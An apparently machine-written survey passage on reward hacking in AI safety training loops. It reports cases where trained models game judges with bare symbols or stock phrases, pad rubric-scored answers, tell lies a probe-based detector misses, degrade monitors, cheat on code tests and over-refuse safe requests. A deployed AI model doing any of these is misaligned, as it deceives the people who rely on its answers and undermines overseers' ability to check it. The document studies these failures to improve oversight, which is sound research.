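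The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. The start depended on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting particular words at step 116 (odds ratio 1.09), the format at step 301 (0.86), and self-praise at step 478 (0.53).

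The formula above may explain why. If a feature accompanies good answers, the covariance is positive, and training for quality also makes the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but if it holds, a safety judge's bias toward a calm and careful tone, for example, could be among the first that a policy exploits, because careful answers are often good ones.

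Exploitation also depends on the policy's ability to produce the feature the judge favors. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and it adopted the format more slowly after exploitation began. In the two combinations without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover during training. The judge was still biased, and the policy might have found the bias with longer training.

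Exploiting the judge also lowered performance on a separate instruction-following test. The original model scored 31.7, a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7.

### Pressure from both sides

A safety loop often optimises a searcher and the model under repair against the same oracle. The searcher earns reward when the oracle reports a failure, and the model earns reward when it does not. The searcher can therefore earn reward by eliciting either real failures or acceptable answers that the oracle wrongly flags, while the model can fail in ways the oracle misses instead of behaving better.

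As repairs reduce real failures, the searcher has more incentive to look for false alarms. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an attack makes the model truly fail half the time. The judge flags 47.5% of the answers. After a repair cuts the true failure rate to 5%, the judge flags only 9.25%. Another attack might cause no real failures but elicit a kind of harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags 15% of the time. The searcher now gets more reward from this second attack, and training the model on the resulting verdicts discourages harmless answers. GPT-Red's attackers found such a false alarm in a programmatic grader that counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols.

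Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025 and is described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), puts both pressures into one model. The model rewrites prompts as an attacker and answers them as a defender. The classifier WildGuard labels whether the prompt and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one. The attacker competes with it for both rewards.

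Two features of the design make it harder to gain reward through trivial strategies. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts are benign, so a defender that refuses everything loses reward on them. The attacker also gets a bonus when its rewritten prompt keeps the original's label, harmful or benign. This discourages it from, for example, turning a benign request into a harmful one to get rewarded when the defender refuses. But WildGuard also supplies this label, so if it misclassifies a disguised harmful request as benign, the defender loses reward for refusing it.

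Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. Since the defender can always refuse, no prompt can push its score below zero at equilibrium. But the score comes from the reward model, so the theorem guarantees safety only as that model judges it. The defender could still give a harmful answer that the reward model scores as safe.

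The researchers therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still found large improvements when WildGuard judged the results. The failure rate on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% after training against WildGuard itself. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the success rate of PAIR attacks on the WildGuard-trained model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of a multi-turn attack fell only from 88% to 80%. Scores on benchmarks with predefined labels also improved, apart from a small decline for Llama on one benchmark.

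These checks make it unlikely that the gain comes entirely from WildGuard's quirks. They are weaker evidence against errors that the judges share, and models from different families often make the same errors.

Safety Self-Play, from January 2026, relies more heavily on one verdict. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, a language-model judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a prohibited request. The rewards are

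$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score}-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-\text{score}}{4}$$

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to one, so they cannot both gain by producing something worthless. The judge also applies explicit guidelines on prohibited uses and accounts for both the intent behind a request and the severity of the violation. None of these measures compares the score with an independent verdict.

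The system also keeps a pool of prompts on which the defender scored badly. It replays them, favouring those with low scores or few replays, and removes a prompt once the defender's score passes a threshold. This should help with real failures that the judge detects. If the low score was a false alarm, the prompt stays in the pool until the defender changes an acceptable answer to suit the judge. If the judge misses a failure, the defender gets a high score and the prompt never enters the pool.

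All 5,000 training goals are harmful, so the reward, unlike Self-RedTeam's, does not penalise needless refusals. When tested after training, the Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 29.6% to 36.2% for four other defences. The comparison leaves out the undefended model, so it does not show how many refusals the training added.

### Rule-based and model-based verifiers in mathematics

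How often a judge errs is a separate question from whether a policy can exploit it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested both on mathematics problems with reference answers. They first compared verifiers' judgments on a fixed set of 8,000 answers with GPT-4o's labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000.

More than 99% of the answers that a rule-based verifier passed were correct. But the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset, usually because the answer was in an unexpected form. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Language models could recognise many of the rejected answers as correct, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that passes an answer if either the rules or a model accepts it.

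They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, which raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with a hybrid that used an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model. To improve the hybrid, they fine-tuned the small model for verification. It became more accurate on the fixed test, but the policy trained against it reached only 55.6 at its best checkpoint and later collapsed.

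Huang and colleagues found the reason by comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 sampled training questions. The two measures stayed close until about step 450, when the training reward jumped. GPT-4o's measure later fell steeply. Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text. The rules reject such an answer, but the hybrid then sends it to its model, whose approval earns the reward.

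GPT-4o is itself a learned oracle, and its verdicts were compared with people's on ordinary answers, not on exploits. There is little doubt about its verdicts here, though, because a lone brace is not a solution and benchmark accuracy also fell.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table's accuracy figures are for answers that the rules had rejected.

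| Verifier | Share of its passes that were correct | Share of correct answers it passed | Fooled by a misleading opening | Fooled by empty symbols | Outcome in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | 23.6% | No divergence |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 29.5% | Divergence near step 450 |
| xVerify, 3B | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | No divergence |

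Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate but also easier to fool with these two tricks. The ordinary model was vulnerable too, but the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the vulnerability.

xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two models write out reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in an answer can steer this reasoning towards approval. They recommend direct classifiers for training, and when they trained a policy with xVerify, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's measure. This is one policy on one kind of task, however. Safety classifiers also give direct verdicts, and people have made some of them pass every harmful response in a test by adding text to it. A direct verdict does not seem to be enough on its own.

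### When the judge scores a rubric

A mathematics verifier compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. For open-ended answers, developers often give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for each prompt, and use the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward. The policy can then exploit the judge's misreading of a criterion or a gap in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of exploitation separately.

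Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of the criteria in each domain.

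Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and asked what share of them the panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria and prompts in the test set. N is 1 if the judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and w is its weight. Counting only new credits separates what the policy has recently learned from errors the judge was already making.

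With the weak judge, the share of apparent new progress that was false by the panel's standard grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. These figures are probably underestimates, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge in much the same way.

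The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They marked a criterion with several requirements as met when the answer satisfied only some of them. They also credited points that the answer implied but never stated, and they accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same mix.

The policy trained against the stronger judge also did better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score improved until the end of training, while the policy trained against the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

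### Errors of the rubric

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained medical model with the original, once with the rubric and once without. They used the model trained against the strong judge, so the judge's misreadings had less effect. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

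On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for concision. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while less than 9% concerned accuracy or things to leave out. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for mentioning nine facts and one point for making no false claims. Even a judge that applies this rubric perfectly can prefer the worse answer. It gives 9 out of 10 to a long answer that mentions all nine facts but adds several errors, and 7 to a short, accurate answer that mentions six of them.

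This is a specification gap, and a better judge cannot remove it. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one did reduce the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a rebalanced rubric, so they have not shown that the rubric's weights caused the decline.

HealthBench would have been a poor test for this problem because its scores rose steadily under the strong judge, while the panel without a rubric found the answers worse. About 76% of its rubric weight also rewards including content. A second benchmark or judge can miss the same flaws as the original rubric or judge.

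A policy could exploit a safety rubric in the same way. If the rubric gives points for a warning, an expression of concern and a referral to a professional, a policy can earn those points by adding all three to an answer that still contains dangerous instructions.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge shows that a better oracle can help a great deal, but size alone does not reliably predict how easily an oracle is fooled. In Huang and colleagues' attacks, the general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted worthless answers 1.2% of the time on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted them 12.0% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report even larger differences between models when the answer is only a single symbol or a stock phrase for starting a piece of reasoning. On average, such answers fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%,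 GPT-4o 14.6% and the reasoning model o1 6.0%.

A policy can learn to do nothing but exploit a weakness of this kind. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers.

Judges that reason before deciding resist the simplest tricks better, but the policy may find more sophisticated ones. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which policies exploited every non-reasoning judge, whatever its size. Policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with a separate reference judge, because their outputs exploited that judge too. One achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Exploiting both judges may be worse for a safety loop than an obvious failure, since it hides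 the usual warning sign, a gap between the training judge's scores and those of a better judge.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges should reduce errors that only one of them makes. Earlier studies had combined judges only for evaluation, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of judges to supply the training reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, keeping the rubrics fixed and varying the judges, and measured the result on HealthBench.

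The untrained model scored 0.257. Training with one judge raised the score to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, between the scores from training with each judge alone. The average keeps part of each judge's errors, so it won't necessarily beat the better judge.

The researchers then weighted each judge by its confidence. A judge's weight is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of its rating under the probabilities it assigned to 1 through 5. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1, and one that splits it equally between 2 and 5 gets about 0.31. When the judges strongly disagreed on an answer, the researchers gave it the average reward of its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the answer has no direct effect on the policy.

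Removing disagreements raised the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 0.307 to 0.347. Using both changes with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave the best score, 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator in these tests, but GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another family, also ranked the combined method first.

The gain is less certain than these scores suggest. In a smaller test, the score was 0.330 after removing 5% of the answers, 0.273 after removing 2% and 0.314 after removing none. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would lower the score so much, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the benefit. The reported intervals for HealthBench don't include these differences, because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. On a science benchmark with five runs per method, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

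The rule about disagreement can fail when an answer is unsafe. If one judge rates a harmful answer 4 and the other notices the danger and rates it 1, the rule removes the answer, so training does not discourage it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could discard cases where a single judge correctly flags a problem. If both judges miss the danger, they agree and the answer stays in. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes, so adding more judges may not help much.

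### Debate

Debate gives the judge an argument against the answer before it decides. Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of "correct" votes, and the critic's was the remaining share. Training used no answer key, but the researchers kept one to measure true accuracy.

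Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth as training continued, and the trained model's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The highest accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Debate with a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

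The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key does not know when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, though, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. Slower training could postpone exploitation, but it does not easily explain the higher peak.

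The critic earns reward for reporting failures, so it can also exploit the judge by raising false alarms. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

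Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that had a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, exploitation came sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique compensated for it.

Mathematics suits debate because a critic can point to a specific wrong step. It is less clear-cut whether an answer about a dangerous subject gives too much detail, and these experiments do not test whether a weak judge could decide that by listening to both sides.

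### Retraining the oracle

The remaining option is to update the oracle as the policy changes. A reward model fitted to the first policy's answers can stop being the best fit after one training step. New labels address this cause of error and let developers correct exploits that nobody anticipated.

In a test that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge approve wrong answers, fine-tuned the judge to reject them, and then trained policies against it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. Retraining blocked the exploits that the policies had been using and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that still fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

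The source of the new labels determines what retraining can correct. If the old oracle labels the new outputs, the new oracle learns to miss the same failures. If a stronger model labels them, the new oracle can inherit that model's errors, including any that the policy has already learned to exploit. Labels from people or from an exact check avoid this, but they cost more.

Retraining also lags behind the policy. Suppose an exploit appears in one output in a thousand and reviewers label 500 random outputs. The sample has about a 39% chance of containing even one example. Once the exploit appears in 5% of outputs, a sample of the same size would contain about 25 examples, but by then the policy will have been learning from the wrong verdicts. Labelling the highest-scoring outputs first could find an exploit sooner, because training makes those outputs more common.

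## When a lie detector supplies the training signal

A detector of bad behaviour can help label a model's training data. The model may then stop the behaviour or continue it in forms the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried this with a lie detector and got both outcomes.

### Cundy and Gleave's design

The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 synthetic examples. Each has facts known to an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

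The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the examples, using the true labels, and kept another 5% for evaluation. They then used the probe to help label the remaining 90%. They imagined cheap labellers, who prefer a lie they don't notice, and expensive labellers, who check every answer that the detector flags. The reward was therefore 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a detected lie.

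The rewards determined which answer in each pair the simulated labellers preferred. The probability of preferring a lie with reward R to the truth was

$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{1}}$$

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper puts the second figure at 5%, which doesn't match its formula.)

Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these preferences with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). For GRPO, they first fitted a reward model to the preferences, then used it to score the policy's answers in groups of eight. DPO uses only the stored pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without sampling new answers from the policy. Neither method uses the detector after the labelling. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often each trained policy lied on the evaluation questions.

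### Sensitivity, exploration and the KL penalty

With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended sharply on the detector's sensitivity. A policy trained with a detector of 95% sensitivity lied in 8% of its answers, and one trained with a detector of 57% sensitivity lied in 93%. Deception rates exceeded 85% when sensitivity was below about 70%.

DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities, and their deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell. The original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so DPO added little deception. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration. A GRPO policy gets separate feedback on eight attempts at the same question, which helps it learn what distinguishes a lie that scores well from one that doesn't. A DPO policy trains on only one fixed pair per question, and its deception rate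 stayed fairly close to the share of pairs in which the labels favoured the lie.

DPO is safer here because it learns less from the labels, but it usually performs worse than methods that train on the policy's own answers. A self-correcting loop that keeps sampling and scoring new answers resembles the GRPO case.

The KL penalty also affected how often policies lied. At a detector sensitivity of about 70%, GRPO policies with a penalty coefficient β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a sensitivity of about 90%, changing β had much less effect. A strong penalty helped because it kept the policy close to a mostly honest reference model, so it would not offer this protection if the reference model lied.

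### Where random misses would put the threshold

Suppose the detector catches each lie with probability t, whatever the lie contains. The average reward for lying is then

$$-1\cdot t + 2\,(1-t) = 2-3t$$

The truth receives a reward of 1, and a lie receives 2 − 3t on average, where t is the detector's sensitivity. Lying therefore has the higher expected reward only when sensitivity is below one third. At 60% sensitivity, a lie would receive 0.2 on average, yet GRPO policies became deceptive once sensitivity fell below 60% to 70%, about twice the predicted threshold.

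Cundy and Gleave use this expression to compare labelling budgets but do not compare it with the observed threshold. That comparison suggests that the detector's misses were systematic and that GRPO learned to produce the lies it missed. For example, a detector that catches 85% of ordinary lies, which make up four fifths of the total, and 10% of the rest has an overall sensitivity of 70%. The average lie then earns a reward of −0.1, but lies of the second kind earn 1.7 on average. A policy that can tell the two kinds apart therefore gains by telling lies of the second kind.

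If a policy could always predict which lies the detector would miss, it could gain reward by lying at any sensitivity below 100%. The observed threshold falls between 100% and the threshold expected if misses were random, but other features of the training could also have shifted it.

| Case | Lying pays when sensitivity is below |
|---|---|
| Random misses, average reward | 33% |
| Random misses, reward model fitted to the preferences | 38% |
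| Random misses, a separate verdict on each answer, one lie in a GRPO group | 50% |
| Observed with the ordinary reward model | about 60–70% |
| Observed with a more accurate reward model | about 75% |
| Fully predictable misses | 100% |

The second row accounts for the conversion of rewards into preferences. If the detector misses lies at random, the labels favour lies overall when 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t exceeds one half, which happens when the detector's sensitivity, t, is below about 38%.

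The third row accounts for GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, point out that this step can move such a threshold. If seven of eight answers are truthful, a single lie gets an advantage of +2.65 when the detector misses it and −2.65 when the detector catches it. The division makes the penalty for a caught lie equal in size to the reward for a missed one, so lying is favored on average at any sensitivity below 50%. The row probably overstates this effect, because a reward model trained on random misses would give all lies about the same score.

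Errors in the reward model seem to have protected honesty rather than undermined it, because the model failed to learn which lies went undetected. When Cundy and Gleave trained a more accurate reward model on the exact rewards, the threshold rose to about 75%. The more accurate model recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's sensitivity was 60%, but only about 35% when it was 88%, because it had fewer examples to learn from. This helps to explain why honesty returned well before sensitivity reached 100%.

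It may not explain why the change was so sudden. Between sensitivities of 70% and 88%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised fell from 55% to 35%, while the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. Moya, Thornley and Lin's hack bias could explain some of the difference, since undetected lies become self-reinforcing once they are common.

Some of the gap may have existed before training. Cundy and Gleave measured sensitivity on lies written by other models, and the detector may already have caught fewer of the policy's own lies. That error would still be systematic, but the policy would not have had to discover it.

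### Experiments that make the errors random

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested the role of systematic errors more directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could earn full reward by cheating on the tests, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged. The monitor was either a probe or a large language model acting as judge. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. They ran each condition ten times.

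Most runs with the probe or the judge still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating and preserved programming ability at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so comparing average rewards correctly favoured honesty. These results are good evidence that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work in training when the model can learn its errors, although the behaviour studied was cheating on code, not lying.

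Bottman and Oblomkov ran a related comparison, mostly on small logic problems. A false claim that a statement follows from given rules always earned a fixed reward. An honest answer earned a larger reward, but only if the model backed it with a valid certificate, such as a list of everything that does follow. In a control condition, a lottery rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the model's certificates had been valid before training, so the average reward was the same at the start.

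When honesty initially earned slightly less reward than bluffing, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five stayed honest or recovered, two were undecided and two collapsed. The model had become better at writing valid certificates, which raised the average reward for honesty. The learnable part of the reward favoured honest answers in this experiment and undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's. In both, the average reward at the start did not determine the outcome, because the policy could improve its odds of being rewarded.

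### Limits of the original experiment

Lying is rewarded only because the experiment assumes that labellers value an undetected lie more than the truth. Its results therefore apply to behaviour that pleases labellers who don't recognise it, such as a reassuring false answer. The experiment cannot show whether labellers usually have this preference. All the examples are synthetic. Every comparison is between a truthful answer and a lie, so the rewards don't reflect how useful different truthful answers are.

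GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 91% of the time. If it mislabels honest and deceptive answers at the same rate, it would label about 9% of a perfectly honest policy's answers as lies. The 8% result is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

The largest model that Cundy and Gleave trained had 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the method to Llama models with up to 405 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty so that each policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. With a detector sensitivity of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. This trend is encouraging, but they ran few experiments at the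 largest size. The result for the smallest model also shows that high sensitivity alone does not guarantee honesty.

The results also support the proposed mechanism. Higher detector sensitivity weakened the reward model's preference for undetected lies, and policies trained with such reward models lied less. The honesty of the reference model mattered about as much. At moderate sensitivities, larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies better, but the greater honesty of larger reference models offset this.

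High sensitivity led to many false positives when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to label. Qwen detectors trained on another dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a sensitivity of 90%. Detectors trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers at high sensitivities.

False alarms matter most if the developer skips an expensive check to save money and penalises every flagged answer. In a preliminary test of this method, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again when the detector's sensitivity exceeded 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant increase, even with many false alarms.

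### Probes as a direct penalty

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, so a policy could change its score only by changing the text of its answers. Later experiments applied probes to the model being trained, so training could also change the activations the probes read.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares fixed probes with probes updated after every training step. Against fixed probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training against updated probes substantially reduced harmful answers. It also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs.

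A probe can mark an answer as bad without showing what a good one would look like, and the quality of the new behaviour varied. On MASK the answers remained coherent, but in the harmfulness experiments the models rarely refused outright, and many of their answers were disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, got a more favourable result without updating the probe. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles whose answers were in a file the model was told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on.

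Much of the difference from Wong and colleagues' programming experiment may come from how easily the model could earn reward honestly. The arithmetic puzzles had a simple pattern that the model could learn, while Qwen3-4B initially solved only 20% of the programming problems. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, so that the model initially solved 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. By the earlier calculation, a detector needs less sensitivity when honest work earns more reward.

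The strength of the penalty also matters. Wong and colleagues found that weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. When they made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs at the strongest setting degenerated into producing only incorrect answers.

A probe may also stop working as a monitor after it is used in training. In the arithmetic experiment, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could adjust the model's activations directly to lower the score. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when the score affected only the reward, and a newly fitted probe recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in every case. But Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty made their probe less reliable, so using the score only in the reward does not always protect the monitor. Earlier work they cite found that penalising suspicious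 written reasoning can likewise make it less revealing without stopping the behaviour.

Even when a detector reads a separate, frozen model, the model being trained can exploit it through the text it writes. Fel and colleagues used such a detector to reduce harmful answers from Mistral 7B and from a Llama model without its refusal training. Harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the selected models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

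## What a loop can learn about its oracle from its own records

A loop's training record can include every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's weights after each update. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that no method is guaranteed to find the oracle's missed failures from this record alone, however long it gets, because the verdicts would be the same whichever passed outputs were wrong.

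### Two worlds with the same record

The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The oracle's yes-or-no verdict on a given output never changes during training.
2. The oracle raises no false alarms, so every output it rejects is a real failure.
3. The training procedure and any monitor use only the prompts, outputs and verdicts, and whatever they can calculate from them.
4. Nobody has outside knowledge that rules out any way of dividing the passed outputs into good ones and missed failures.

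Suppose a user asks how to take a certain medicine. The policy answers "with food" 60% of the time (output A) and "on an empty stomach" 40% of the time (output B), and the judge passes both. These verdicts are consistent with at least three possibilities.

| World | Truth about the medicine | Verdicts | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe either way | Both pass | 0% |
| 1 | Safe only with food | Both pass | 40% |
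| 2 | Safe only on an empty stomach | Both pass | 60% |

If we train the same model in each world with the same random choices, the starting weights are identical, so the policy writes the same output to the same prompt. The judge gives the same verdict, which leads to the same update, so the weights are still identical at the next step. By repeating this argument, Moya, Thornley and Lin show that the records never diverge. The reward curves, gradients and probabilities are identical too, and asking the same judge more questions produces the same answers in every world.

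The construction works for any number of outputs. Let R be 1 if an output passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if the output is good and 0 if it is a failure. Any world with truth c then has a partner with truth R − c, where the rejected outputs have the same truth values and the passed outputs have the opposite ones.

### Detection, identification and control

Proposition 4.1 concerns detecting whether any failures were missed. A reliable monitor would stay silent in World 0 and raise an alarm in World 1, but the record it works from is the same in both. If it raises the alarm 80% of the time in World 1, it does so equally often in World 0, where no failures were missed.

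Proposition 4.2 is about identifying which passed outputs are wrong. Knowing that one of the two answers about the medicine is a failure helps little, because that is true in both World 1 and World 2. A monitor that labels B as the failure is right in World 1 and wrong in World 2. Its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to one, so it does no better than a coin flip in at least one of them.

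Proposition 4.3 concerns whether a developer can reduce missed failures without identifying them, by adding a correction to the training updates. Moya, Thornley and Lin call a correction selective if it makes missed failures less likely without making good outputs less likely. A selective correction must make B less likely but not A in World 1, and the opposite in World 2. A correction calculated from the record is the same in both worlds, so it cannot be selective in both.

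This limit applies to the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its reference. The penalty does restrict how much the probability of a missed failure can change. If K is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference, that probability can differ from its value under the reference by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points in either direction when K is 0.02. But the penalty can also undo an improvement. If training on other prompts had raised the share of A from 60% to 80%, pulling the policy back to the reference would increase missed failures in World 1 from 20% to 40%.

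Moya, Thornley and Lin illustrate the problem in a small simulated policy, using another penalty, this one on the size of the reward gradient. They evaluated each training run under two opposite sets of truth labels. Without the penalty, training was selective at every recorded moment under the first set and never under the second. With the strongest penalty, it was never selective under the first set and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second. Adjusting the penalty changed the set of labels under which training was selective, and nothing in the record indicated which set was correct.

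### What happens when the premises fail

Developers sometimes change the oracle during a loop by adding tests or retraining a judge. If they base the change only on the existing record, as when they retrain a judge on its own labels, they would make the same change in every world, and the proof still works. If people or an exact check supply new labels, those labels can differ between the worlds, and the proof no longer applies to the outputs those labels settle. However, the paper's condition for the growth of missed failures requires a fixed oracle, because a new test can change the pass rate even when the policy stays the same.

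Allowing false alarms adds possible worlds without removing any, so all three limits still hold. But fewer missed failures and a rising pass rate no longer guarantee more good outputs. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are good answers that the judge wrongly rejects. Training might eliminate these but add only 4 percentage points to the share of outputs that are good and pass. The policy would then give fewer good answers overall, even if its missed failures had declined.

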